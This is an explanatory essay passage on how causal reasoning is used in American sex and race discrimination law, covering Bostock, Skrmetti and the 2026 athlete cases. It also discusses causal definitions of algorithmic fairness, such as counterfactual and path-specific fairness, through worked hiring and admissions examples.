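In *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, Hu doubts that experts in court keep the two tasks separate. The paper describes a dispute over racial disparities in sentencing. One expert divides the defendants by whether they have violated parole, arguing that violators and non-violators are distinct classes of people. Another objects that parole violations are partly an effect of race, so controlling for them biases the result. Hu argues that such disagreements are often really about race, though the experts present this one as a disagreement about statistics.

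These experts would benefit from saying which effect they want to measure. The first expert is right to compare defendants with the same record if the question is what the judge added at sentencing, and the second is right to object if the question is how race affected the sentence through the whole justice system. They might also disagree about whether parole officers report Black people's violations more readily, which they could investigate. A narrower form of Hu's point would remain, because someone would still have to decide whether the court is responsible only for what its judges add, and statistical training gives an expert no special authority to decide that.

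Gaebler and colleagues would probably accept this. They connect their target to disparate treatment, the American legal term for treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, but they decline to rank it above broader targets. They point out that the process has no natural starting point. An analyst could begin when an officer stops someone, when the officer first sees the person, or when a commander decides where to patrol. For some purposes even birth would be too late, since discrimination against a child's parents affects the child.

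The law sometimes narrows the choice by specifying whose conduct is at issue. When it does not, an expert who sees the results first can choose the target that suits the client. The company's expert, knowing that holding the rating fixed removes all 10 points, could define discrimination as whatever managers do after they receive the ratings. The applicants' expert could define it as any difference in hiring between the groups and report a gap of 19 points. A court can guard against this by requiring both experts, before either opens the files, to name their targets and explain why the company should answer for only those steps.

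## Choosing the comparison in sex discrimination cases

American courts often decide discrimination claims by asking whether the outcome would have been different if the person's race or sex had been different. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020), in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, take the test's best-known wording from a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had charged women more than men for the same pension plan because women live longer on average. The Court asked whether the department treated an employee in a way that "but for that person's sex would be different". A woman would have paid less if she had been a man, so the department had violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of sex.

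The test was easy to apply because the department's rule depended on only one fact about an employee, her sex. It is much harder to apply when a rule depends on how a person's sex relates to something else about them.

### One dismissal, two diagrams

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) combined three cases in which employers had fired workers for being gay or transgender. At the hearing, the employees' lawyer Pamela Karlan described two employees who both say they married their partner Bill last weekend. The employer fires the man and gives the woman a couple of days off. If the man had been a woman, he would have kept his job. The employers replied that the right comparison for a man with a husband is a woman with a wife, whom the employer would also have fired.

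Six justices sided with the employees and three dissented. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent listed four kinds of employee, to show what an employer who fires gay people is reacting to:

| Employee | Attracted to | Same-sex attraction | Fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Yes | Yes |
| Woman | Men | No | No |
| Woman | Women | Yes | Yes |
| Man | Women | No | No |

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, represent each side's reasoning as a diagram. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion splits being gay into two variables, the employee's own sex and the sex he is attracted to:

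employee's sex → dismissal ← sex the employee is attracted to

Fired = 1 if the two sexes are the same, and otherwise 0

Alito treats being gay as a single variable, and draws no arrow from sex:

same-sex attraction → dismissal

Fired = 1 if the employee is attracted to the same sex, and otherwise 0

The two diagrams give different results for a man attracted to men. In the majority's diagram, setting his sex to "woman" leaves him attracted to men, so he moves from the first row of the table to the second and keeps his job. In Alito's diagram, the same change leaves him attracted to his own sex, so he moves to the third row and loses his job. Each side has applied the but-for test correctly to its own diagram.

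More evidence about whom the employer fires could not show which diagram is right, because both equations give the same answer in every row. Any two of the first three columns determine the other one, so no comparison can change only the employee's sex. The majority's comparison also changes his sexual orientation, and Alito's changes the sex he is attracted to. The two sides understand causation in the same way but disagree about what to hold fixed, although a post on the law blog Notice & Comment suggests that the choice depends on how we understand causation.

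Alito argued that his comparison captures the employer's real motive. The employer does not object to attraction to men, since it keeps the women who are attracted to men. That is a fair description of the motive, and evidence could confirm it. But an employer who objects to same-sex attraction objects to a relation between an employee's sex and someone else's, and the justices disagreed about whether that amounts to objecting to the employee's sex.

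The result also depends on whether the test is about individuals or groups. Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women, five of each are gay, and it fires all ten. It has fired 5% of the men and 5% of the women. Yet in the majority's diagram, changing any employee's sex would reverse what happened to that employee. For the 100 people attracted to men, being a man instead of a woman raises the chance of dismissal from 0 to 1, and for the 100 attracted to women it lowers it from 1 to 0:

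Average effect of being a man = (100 × 1 + 100 × (−1)) ÷ 200 = 0

An analyst who looked only for a gap between men and women would find nothing, although sex made a difference to all 200 people.

### What a husband or a dress means

Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman wrote their essay before the Court ruled, and two of them had signed a brief supporting the employees. They think that imagining a change in one employee's sex cannot decide such a case, even when it leads to the answer they favour. Extending Kohler-Hausmann's argument about race and diplomas, they argue that changing an employee's sex also changes what the employee's other traits mean. A dress defies expectations when a man wears it but not when a woman does. Anyone applying the test must therefore hold fixed either the conduct (wearing a dress) or its relation to expectations (defying them). The idea of causation gives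 no reason to prefer either choice, and people choose whichever fits what they already think employers may do.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann support that last point by comparing discrimination with negligence, where courts also use a but-for test. Suppose a driver doing 65 miles an hour in a 25-mile zone hits a child. The child would still have been hurt if the driver had been doing 70, but no court would make that comparison. A court would ask what would have happened at 25, because that was the speed limit. The driver's duty determines which comparison to make, and the causal test then shows whether breaking that duty made a difference. In discrimination cases, they argue, the Court tries to apply the test without first specifying the duty, hoping the test will reveal what counts as discrimination.

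The 2020 essay proposes a different procedure. A court would find out what people expect of men and women, ask whether those expectations explain the employer's decision, and then judge whether acting on them is wrong in the way Title VII forbids. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), for example, a firm held back a woman whom it considered too aggressive, although it objected to aggression only in women.

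This procedure can detect cases that the but-for test misses. Dembroff and colleagues imagine an employer who fires both men and women for being emotive and caring, because he looks down on anything he considers effeminate. An employee of the other sex would also have been fired, yet the employer's ideas about women explain the dismissal.

It also applies very broadly. A rule against promoting anyone who has ever been late holds women back because they do more of the caring at home, so Dembroff and colleagues count its effect on women as explained by sex. (American law usually treats such rules separately, as disparate impact.) Almost everything then depends on the final judgement about which expectations are harmful, and they say they have no room to defend a theory of that. Two people could agree that ideas about femininity explain why a company fired a woman for dressing like a man, and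 still disagree about whether the company may have a dress code.

The proposal still involves causal questions. Saying that an expectation explains a dismissal suggests that the employer might have acted differently if people had not held that expectation, and historians and psychologists could collect evidence on that. But Dembroff and colleagues have given up the idea that we can answer the question by imagining a change to one employee while society stays the same.

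### Whether the law can choose the comparison

Hu's *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025) extends the challenge from courts to philosophers. Most leading philosophical accounts hold that an action discriminates on the basis of sex if sex causes the bad outcome in the right way. Hu argues that attempts to settle whether sex was the cause beg the question, assuming what they are meant to prove.

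In *Bostock*, the case for either side's comparison can be circular. The majority's comparison lets a man's orientation change along with his sex. One defense is that orientation, unlike height or job title, is partly a matter of sex. But if the reason for grouping them together is that firing a man for loving men mistreats him because of his sex, the defense is circular. Alito's comparison holds orientation fixed. If the reason is that orientation is a separate trait that employers may lawfully consider, his comparison already relies on the premise that considering it is not sex discrimination.

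The strongest reply is that a statute or an earlier ruling can settle which comparison to use, so judges do not have to choose it themselves. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann's example of religion supports this reply better than they allow. Suppose an employer bans all religious symbols and fires a Christian for wearing a cross. If the analyst holds the cross fixed and imagines the employee as a Muslim, the employer has no reason to fire her, since a cross is not a symbol of her faith. If the analyst holds religious observance fixed, she wears a headscarf and is fired too. They conclude that only a view about what religious employees are owed can decide between these comparisons. But Title VII defines religion to include "all aspects of religious observance and practice", and requires employers to accommodate it where they reasonably can. Even a judge who thinks workplaces should be free of religion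 can apply that definition.

The law settled part of *Bostock* in the same way. Title VII protects any "individual", so equal dismissal rates for men and women are no defence. Sex need only be one but-for cause of the dismissal, so an employer cannot avoid liability by pointing to another. Since 2020, lower courts have known which comparison to make when the employee is gay, whether or not their judges agree with the ruling.

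But the statute did not settle which variable to hold fixed. Both sides in *Bostock* said they were following its words, took "sex" to mean biological sex and accepted the but-for test. The reply therefore shows that a judge can often avoid begging the question once a legislature or a higher court has chosen, but not how the first court to face the choice could have made it from the causal facts. It also helps only with what the law counts as discrimination, so a philosopher who wants to know what discrimination is cannot cite Title VII as proof.

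Some readers of Title VII go further and say that courts need no theory of discrimination to apply it, because it forbids any act for which sex was a motive. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann answer that separate toilets for men and women would then be discriminatory, and so would calling one employee "he" and another "she". Gorsuch has since made a similar point. In *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026), a US Supreme Court case about school sports, he wrote that everyone in *Bostock* had agreed that firing someone because of sex was unlawful, so the only question left was whether sex was a cause. In his view, courts in other cases must also ask whether the law forbids the distinction. Three justices who disagreed with him about much of the case agreed with him on this.

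### One drug, two purposes

*United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) concerned a Tennessee law that stops doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress that some people feel because their sex and their gender identity do not match. Doctors may still prescribe the same drugs to minors for certain other conditions, such as puberty that starts too early. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a state that classifies people by sex must show that the classification is substantially related to an important objective. Most other laws need only a rational basis. Much therefore depended on whether Tennessee had classified its patients by sex, and the answer varied with what one held fixed:

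| Held fixed | Patient is female | Patient is male |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at facial hair that looks too masculine | Doctor may treat | Doctor may not treat |
| Treatment is for gender dysphoria | Doctor may not treat | Doctor may not treat |

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent used the comparison in the upper row, but the majority used the one in the lower row and ruled 6–3 for Tennessee. The majority reasoned that even under *Bostock*, changing a patient's sex would make no difference, because a boy who wanted testosterone would also need a diagnosis that the law accepts.

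Twenty-one philosophers at Yale, including Hu and Dembroff, had filed a brief against the law. *Philosophical Malpractice* (2025), an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine attacking the brief, quotes its main passage. Tennessee described its law as a ban on "sex-inconsistent" treatment for every minor. The philosophers said one could describe the same law as two bans, one keeping girls from masculinising treatments open to boys and one keeping boys from feminising treatments open to girls.

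The essay objects that one can split up almost any rule like this. "Don't sleep with your relatives" becomes a list in which one person must avoid the Smiths and another the Joneses, yet nobody thinks a ban on incest discriminates between families. The objection shows that being able to rewrite a rule is not enough to prove that it classifies people by sex, but not that Tennessee's law resembles the ban on incest. A law against marrying outside one's race also applies to everyone, and the Supreme Court still held in 1967 that such a law classified people by race. Splitting that law into a rule for Black people and a rule for white people shows that whom a person may marry depends on that person's race.

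The philosophers also argued that a doctor cannot tell whether a treatment is "sex-inconsistent" without knowing the patient's sex. The Philosophers' Magazine replies that a doctor needs to know only whether the treatment is for gender dysphoria. The philosophers could answer that the diagnosis refers to the patient's sex. The majority responded to arguments of this kind by saying that merely mentioning sex does not trigger the stricter standard, especially in medicine, where some treatments are closely connected to sex.

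The two sides also disagree about which patients are alike. According to the essay, a girl with unusual facial hair and a boy with gender dysphoria are very different, because treatment lets her develop normally but interrupts his healthy development. The brief argues that anatomy does not determine how anyone should live, and that Tennessee treats the two differently because it wants minors to conform to stereotypes about their sex. Long-term studies could show how treatment affects patients' distress, fertility and general health, which would matter a great deal to whether the ban is wise, but they would not show whether the girl and the boy are asking for the same thing.

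### Separate teams

In the athlete cases, nobody disputed that the laws classified by sex. Idaho's 2020 law and West Virginia's 2021 law limited girls' and women's teams to people who are biologically female. Lindsay Hecox, a university student in Idaho, had gone through male puberty before taking hormones. B.P.J., a West Virginia pupil, had taken puberty blockers and then hormones, and did not go through male puberty. The majority calls both athletes biological males who identify as female, while the dissent calls B.P.J. a transgender girl.

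The Court decided *Little v. Hecox* and *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* together on June 30, 2026, and upheld both laws. The three dissenters would have dismissed Hecox's case as moot, because Hecox had sworn to give up women's sports.

B.P.J. also brought a claim under Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in federally funded education, and the Court unanimously rejected it. Sotomayor applied the but-for test and found that sex was a cause, because the school would have allowed B.P.J. on the girls' team if B.P.J.'s recorded sex at birth had been female. But regulations under Title IX have permitted separate teams since 1975, and B.P.J. accepted both the regulations and the biological meaning of "sex", so justices with very different views of transgender rights could agree on the outcome. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed only because of that concession, and suggested that "sex"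 in Title IX may mean more than sex at birth.

On equal protection, the Court divided 6–3. The states defended their laws as keeping girls' sports safe and fair, and B.P.J. agreed that this justifies excluding most males. The justices disagreed about whom to compare B.P.J. with. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, imagined two boys of the same size, strength and speed, one of whom identifies as a girl. He reasoned that if a school may exclude the boy who identifies as male, the Constitution does not require it to admit the other. Sotomayor replied that even a small, slow boy has whatever athletic advantage comes with his sex. If B.P.J. had no such advantage, she argued, the right comparison was with other girls.

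The experts disagreed on the factual question of whether B.P.J. had an athletic advantage. B.P.J.'s expert said the main known cause of the average difference between men's and women's performance is testosterone in the blood, which B.P.J. had never had at male levels. The state's expert said boys outperform girls even before puberty. Sotomayor wanted to send the case back for a trial court to examine the question, and she acknowledged that West Virginia might still win. Kavanaugh wrote that the medical question was unsettled, but that the law would stand even if B.P.J. was right about it. He held that a classification by sex has to fit the state's aims in general, not for every athlete or small group.

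Earlier rulings did not require that answer. In 1996 the Court had ordered the Virginia Military Institute to admit women because some women would want and manage its harsh training, even though most would not. Sotomayor thought the same reasoning protected a small group of transgender girls. Kavanaugh thought sport was different, because everyone accepts separate teams and when one athlete gets a place or medal, another misses out. Hellman observes in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* that American law usually forbids using sex as a stand-in for other traits but allows it when sex tracks "real differences" between men and women, and that it is surprisingly unclear when and why the exception applies.

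Facts from B.P.J.'s school career could support either opinion's view of fairness. Everyone who tried out for the girls' cross-country team got a place, so B.P.J. kept nobody off it. But B.P.J. also won the state girls' championship in shot put, which another girl would otherwise have won. A trial could have established how much of the winning throw was due to B.P.J.'s sex, but not how many athletes a state may wrongly exclude to keep a rule simple to apply.

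## Choosing which causal paths are unfair

A court can choose its comparison after somebody complains, but a company that scores applicants with software has to choose before anyone applies, because the program needs a rule. Since 2017, computer scientists have proposed several causal definitions of fairness for such programs. Each requires the user to make a moral choice, usually about which influences of race or sex are unfair.

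In the hiring dispute, the company discriminated by 19 points if the path through referrals is unfair, and by 10 if it is fair. Records can show how much of the gap comes through each path, but not whether the referral path is fair.

### Labels for attributes, variables and paths

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let G be the person's group, X everything else the program knows about her, and Ŷ_g the program's prediction when an intervention sets her group to g. The prediction is *counterfactually fair* if, for every value y and every other group g′:

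P(Ŷ_g = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_g′ = y | X = x, G = g)

The left side concerns the person as she is, and the right side the same person with her group changed and everything it affects recalculated.

The user's moral choice here is which attributes to list as protected. Once race is on the list, every path from race to the prediction counts as unfair. Kusner and colleagues add that the list should normally include the causes of a protected attribute, such as the race of a person's mother. Silva, who helped write the original definition, stresses in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that this was only advice. Silva regards the list as a value judgement that no automated procedure should make.

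The definition allows a program to use race. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars, while people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that knows only the colour of the car will overcharge people of that race. Let the preference for red be X = αG + βU and the accident rate be γU, where G is race and U is aggression. An insurer that knows both race and colour can predict accidents with (γ/β)(X − αG), which equals γU and so does not depend on race.

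Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, attach the labels to variables further down the diagram. A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows leads to it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable. A *proxy* is a variable that the attribute affects and that the user thinks should not influence the prediction, such as a person's name. For a proxy Q, a prediction avoids proxy discrimination if, for all values q and q′:

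P(Ŷ | do(Q = q)) = P(Ŷ | do(Q = q′))

These two kinds of label have opposite defaults. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptic, who treats every path as unfair unless a resolving variable justifies it, and a benevolent observer, who treats every path as fair unless it runs through a proxy. If the user labels nothing in the hiring diagram, the sceptic counts all 19 points as discrimination and the benevolent observer counts none. Leaving the labels blank is therefore also a moral choice, much like deciding which side in a court case has the burden of proof.

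Labels can also apply to whole paths. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as a *path-specific effect*, the part of an effect that travels along a chosen set of paths. Along those paths, the analyst changes the person's group, and along all the others the group stays as it was. Suppose that group affects both referrals R and trade certificates C, and that neither affects the other. The effect of a change from B to A along the referral path is then:

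E[H(B, R(A), C(B))] − E[H(B, R(B), C(B))]

Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of unfair paths a "domain specific issue". A fitness test that women pass less often may be a fair requirement for a builder but not for an accountant, even if the causal diagram is the same for both jobs. Once the user has chosen the unfair paths, their method looks for the model that best fits the data while keeping the effect along those paths between two limits. Choosing the limits is also a value judgement, since they represent how much discrimination the user will tolerate.

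They tried this on records of about 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used a program called COMPAS to predict re-offending. For illustration, they assumed that the path from race through previous convictions was fair, so only the direct effect counted as discrimination. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of re-offending by 1.3. Keeping that number between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out of the model reduced it to 64.0%. Someone who believes that police arrest Black people more readily might call the path through convictions unfair too, but these figures do not show how much removing that path would reduce accuracy.

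### Correcting one applicant's score

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct the information about each person instead of restricting the model. Their method estimates the background variables from the person's record, changes the person's group along the unfair paths only, and recalculates everything the change affects.

Suppose the hiring company trains a program on its past decisions. The program scores applicants by their chance of being hired, which is 0.10 + 0.10 × G + 0.30 × R, where G is 1 for group A and R is 1 for a referral. An applicant from group B without a referral scores 10%. If only the direct path is unfair, the correction has two steps:

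1. Leave her referral status alone.
2. Set G to 1 in the hiring equation. Her score becomes 0.10 + 0.10 = 20%.

If the referral path is unfair as well, the program also has to ask whether she would have had a referral as a member of group A:

1. In group B, applicants have a referral if the background variable V is at most 0.30. She has none, so her V lies between 0.30 and 1.
2. Set G to 1 in the referral equation, which raises the limit to 0.60. The chance that her V lies below it is 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 43%.
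3. Set G to 1 in the hiring equation. Her score becomes 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.43 = 33%.

The same steps give these scores for everyone:

| | Original score | Referral path fair | Referral path unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A with a referral | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group A without a referral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B with a referral | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Group B without a referral | 10% | 20% | 33% |
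| Gap between the groups' averages | 19 points | 9 points | 0 points |

In the last column, two applicants without referrals receive different scores because of their groups. Silva defends this feature against critics who worried that counterfactual fairness would treat an outstanding disabled student as average. If a disability lowers grades, a disabled applicant with the same grades as another applicant would probably have done better without the disability. A suitable model then gives the disabled applicant at least as high a score as the other applicant.

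Silva is more troubled by what happens afterwards. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced against them may be more likely to default on a loan, and correcting the score does not reduce that prejudice. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the risk, so that the borrower does not bear most of the cost of failure.

Corrections usually make predictions less accurate, but the loss can be hard to interpret. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of American law students from a survey of 21,790 people at 163 schools. A model using all the data, including race and sex, had a typical error of 0.873, compared with 0.918 and 0.929 for their two counterfactually fair models. But Kusner and colleagues also believed that race and sex had biased the grades. The fair models may therefore have lost some accuracy because they left out the effects of unfair treatment,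 as they were designed to.

### Whether counterfactual fairness only means equal rates

With the referral path labelled unfair, both groups in the table average 38%. This is an example of *demographic parity*, a much simpler standard that requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | G = A) = P(Ŷ = y | G = B)

(In the table only the averages match, so the program's scores meet a weaker version of the standard.) Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two standards are nearly equivalent. They say a counterfactually fair program satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any program with demographic parity counterfactually fair. On several data sets, three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness did worse than two simple methods that equalised the groups and kept the order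 of people within each group.

Silva accepts the first claim only for the simplest diagrams, with no confounding and every path labelled unfair, and rejects the second. Silva imagines a program that measures how many standard deviations each person's test score lies above or below their own group's average. The results have the same distribution in both groups. But someone who scored one standard deviation above group B's average might not have been equally far above group A's average as a member of group A. If the correlation between the scores a person would get as a member of each group is 0.5, such people would on average have been only half a standard deviation above it. No experiment can measure that correlation, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

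The hiring equations depend on a similar assumption, that anyone with a referral in group B would also have had one in group A. The company's records would fit equally well if a person's referral status in one group were independent of what it would have been in the other. The correction would then give every applicant from group B a score of 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 38%. The groups' averages would still match, but a referred applicant from group B would drop from 50% to 38%.

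Silva is right that the definitions differ, and the difference could decide whether this applicant gets the job. Rosenblatt and Witter still have a practical point, because when every path is unfair, an auditor can check from the records whether the groups have equal rates, but not whether each person received the score she would have had in the other group. If the referral path is fair, the definitions no longer resemble each other, since the corrected averages are then 38% and 29%.

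### A college that admits by lottery

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when a college bases its admissions policy on such definitions. They simulated 100,000 applicants, about a third of them from a target group with fewer educational opportunities, and a college that could admit half the applicants. The college saw only each applicant's race and test score. It wanted as many graduates as possible and also valued diversity: admitting someone from the target group counted as much as an extra 25 percentage points in that person's chance of graduating.

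Nilforoshan and colleagues labelled one path unfair, from race through educational opportunities to the test score and then to admission. This path could represent access to test preparation, while the path through real academic preparation counted as fair. The only policy that satisfied the resulting fairness constraint was to ignore the scores and admit everyone with a probability of 50%. On average, this lottery would give the target group about 16,700 of the 50,000 places. They show that a policy with separate cut-off scores for each group could admit more students from the target group and produce more graduates than the lottery.

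The hiring company would have the same problem if it applied counterfactual fairness strictly to a rule that used only group and referral. Let a₁ and a₀ be the chances of being hired for applicants from group A with and without a referral, and let b₁ and b₀ be the chances for group B. Each applicant's chance must equal the average chance that she would have had in the other group. In the original equations, referred applicants from B would also have had a referral in A, and unreferred applicants from A would also have had none in B. Half of the referred applicants from A would have lost their referral in B. So:

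b₁ = a₁

a₀ = b₀

a₁ = ½ × b₁ + ½ × b₀

Substituting a₁ for b₁ in the last equation gives a₁ = b₀, so all four chances are equal and the company must hire by lottery. The corrected scores in the earlier table do not meet this strict requirement. They average over the unseen V, and a referred applicant from group A who scores 50% would have averaged 41% in group B.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that a lottery follows whenever changing race along the unfair paths could turn any applicant's record into any other record from the other group. If changing race moved every test score by the same number of points, the college could avoid a lottery by using cut-offs that differed by that number. If it also recorded applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age, though this would hardly be fairer. Versions of the definition that compare broader groups of applicants can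 also avoid the lottery.

A more general theorem covers other causal definitions, including some that need no path labels. *Counterfactual equalised odds* requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. *Conditional principal fairness* compares applicants who are alike both in how they would do if admitted and in how they would do if rejected. The value judgement in these definitions is about the outcome, since somebody has to decide that graduation is what a place should reward. For almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies either of them, or path-specific fairness, is worse than some alternative by the standards of every decision-maker the theorem covers. (*Counterfactual predictive parity*, which requires rejected applicants of each race to have been equally likely to graduate if admitted,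 escapes the general theorem but fails in the college example.)

The theorem covers decision-makers who may disagree about the value of diversity but rank applicants within each race the same way, which in the example is by their chance of graduating. Someone who thinks that a place should reward effort, or that using a tainted score is wrong even when everyone benefits, need not accept that ranking. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather put the preference for diversity directly into the college's goals and then predict each policy's results. This makes the consequences clearer, but someone still has to choose the 25 points.

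### Paths that no data can separate

A user may want to label two paths differently even though no data could measure their effects separately. Suppose another company hires anyone with a referral, a trade certificate or both. Good schools provide both and other schools provide neither. In group A, 60% of applicants went to a good school, compared with 40% in group B, so the company hires 60% of A and 40% of B.

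The applicants say that it is unfair for schooling to help people through referrals, but fair for it to help them through certificates:

group → school → referral → hiring (unfair)

group → school → certificate → hiring (fair)

To measure the unfair effect, an analyst has to give each applicant from group B the referral that she would have had with a group A upbringing, while leaving her certificate as it is. This requires knowing which school she would have attended in each of two lives. The records do not say, and different assumptions give different answers:

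- If everyone from group B who went to a good school would also have gone to one in group A, then 60% would have a referral or a certificate. The unfair effect is 60 − 40 = 20 points.
- If the two schools are unrelated, then 1 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 76% would have at least one of them. The unfair effect is 36 points.

The effect can exceed the total gap of 20 points because the calculation lets someone keep a certificate from one school career and gain a referral from another. The school in this diagram is a *recanting witness*, a term that Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl introduced in 2005. The problem arises when two paths from group to outcome run together as far as some variable and then separate, and the analyst wants to measure only one of them. The variable would need a different value for each path, like a witness who changes their story. Even an experiment that assigned people's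 groups at random would not help, since each person would still attend only one school.

The problem disappears if both paths through the school are labeled fair or both are labeled unfair, because the effect through schooling as a whole is 20 points under any assumption. The limit therefore applies only to moral views that distinguish between the two paths. Someone may have good reasons for such a view, but a court that adopted it could not order the company to measure the result exactly.

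Hidden confounders can also prevent an analyst from measuring the effect along a path. Nabi and Shpitser suggest collecting data on the confounder, estimating the effect of a larger set of paths that includes the unfair ones, or calculating a range for the unfair effect. The larger set is useful only if the extra paths do not cancel out some of the unfair effect. For the two paths through the school, the range is 20 to 60 points. Nabi and Shpitser object to an earlier proposal to remove arrows from the diagram until the calculation works, because this amounts to "redefining success".

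*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) instead redefines path-specific effects in terms of interventions on the recanting witness, so that data can determine them. But these effects do not add up exactly to the total effect, so a tribunal could not simply divide the gap among them.

### Business necessity and a change in enforcement

American employment law has its own way of labelling causal paths as fair or unfair. Under Title VII, a practice that disadvantages a protected group may be unlawful even if nobody intended the disadvantage. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. The employer can defend the practice by showing business necessity.

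Plečko and Bareinboim build this defence into their method. They start from a formula that Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim published in 2018, which splits a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The spurious part comes from common causes or other links between group and outcome that are not effects of group. If people from the company's home town are more likely to belong to group A, for example, and managers prefer local applicants, some of the gap is due to the town. In the notation used for the hiring example, where "| B" means an average over the people actually in group B, the parts are:

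Direct = E[H(A, R(B)) | B] − E[H(B, R(B)) | B] = 0.29 − 0.19 = 0.10

Indirect = E[H(A, R(A)) | B] − E[H(A, R(B)) | B] = 0.38 − 0.29 = 0.09

Spurious = E[H(A, R(A)) | A] − E[H(A, R(A)) | B] = 0.38 − 0.38 = 0

The user then lists the variables that count as business necessities. Putting referrals on the list has the same effect as labelling their path fair. With several mediators, the user has to split the indirect part further. In the COMPAS data, race may affect juvenile offences, adult offences and the seriousness of the current charge, and a court might allow a program to use some of these but not others.

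Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use the same idea to reinterpret the conflict between two fairness criteria. Statistical parity (also called demographic parity) requires equal rates across groups, while *predictive parity* requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group. Earlier work had shown that the two are generally incompatible. Plečko and Bareinboim place them on a spectrum that depends on how much counts as business necessity. A program still can't satisfy both when they conflict, but on their view, choosing between them means deciding which causal paths to allow.

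Even after allowing a path, the user may have to decide how strongly it can affect the result. Suppose a program gives each referred applicant a 51% chance of doing well in the job and every other applicant a 49% chance. If the company hires everyone above 50%, a 2-point difference in predictions becomes a 100-point difference in hiring rates. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes between *weak* business necessity, which would allow the 2-point difference but not its amplification, and *strong* business necessity, which would allow both.

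The law's treatment of such paths has changed several times. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them had done well. In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win by requiring workers to prove that a practice lacked justification. Congress reversed this in 1991, again requiring employers to show that the practice was related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

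On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Applicants could still sue under Title VII, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But after the order, a company that relied on referrals had less reason to fear a federal investigation, even though referrals still accounted for 9 points of its gap.

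Some of the disagreement over the order is factual. According to the order, the threat of liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, and researchers could test this by studying how employers behave. Evidence could also show whether referrals help a company choose good workers. Suppose 80% of referred employees stay for a year, compared with 70% of others. An employer and an applicant could accept both percentages and still disagree about whether the difference makes referrals necessary or merely convenient.

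Even after a company decides that a path is unfair, it still has to choose what to do about it. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. The correction that gives an unreferred applicant 33% in group B but 20% in group A could violate that rule. The company might do better to stop using referrals, or to help more people from group B get them.

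### Who applies the labels

The early papers were vague about who should make these choices, and in their examples the researchers usually made them. Chiappa and Gillam state that the effect of gender through choice of department at Berkeley "is not unfair". Kusner and colleagues reach the same judgement because, they argue, applicants control which course they choose. They add that free will overrides whatever cultural conditions led women to choose differently. Anyone who blames those conditions could reject that judgement without disputing the diagram.

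More recent work pays more attention to who decides which paths are unfair. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. Companies are likely to use the method this way, but doing so lets the company in the hiring dispute reduce its measured discrimination from 19 points to 10 by calling referrals fair.

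Zanna and colleagues want to separate the technical analysis from the final decision. Analysts would document their assumptions, while judgements about which paths are permissible might also need input from lawyers, auditors, experts in the field and the people affected. They propose a form called a *Causal Card*, which would accompany the results and record:

- the decision and the claim about fairness
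- the diagram or diagrams behind the claim
- important assumptions and omissions, including the labels on paths
- whether the finding survives under plausible alternatives
- whether the claim is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved
- what the institution did in response

The hiring company could report on its card that the direct effect is 10 points, that another 9 come through referrals, and that the personnel director regards referrals as fair. A rejected applicant could then challenge the director's judgement without redoing the statistics. Even if the company consults more people, managers and rejected applicants may still disagree about referrals, so somebody needs the authority to decide.

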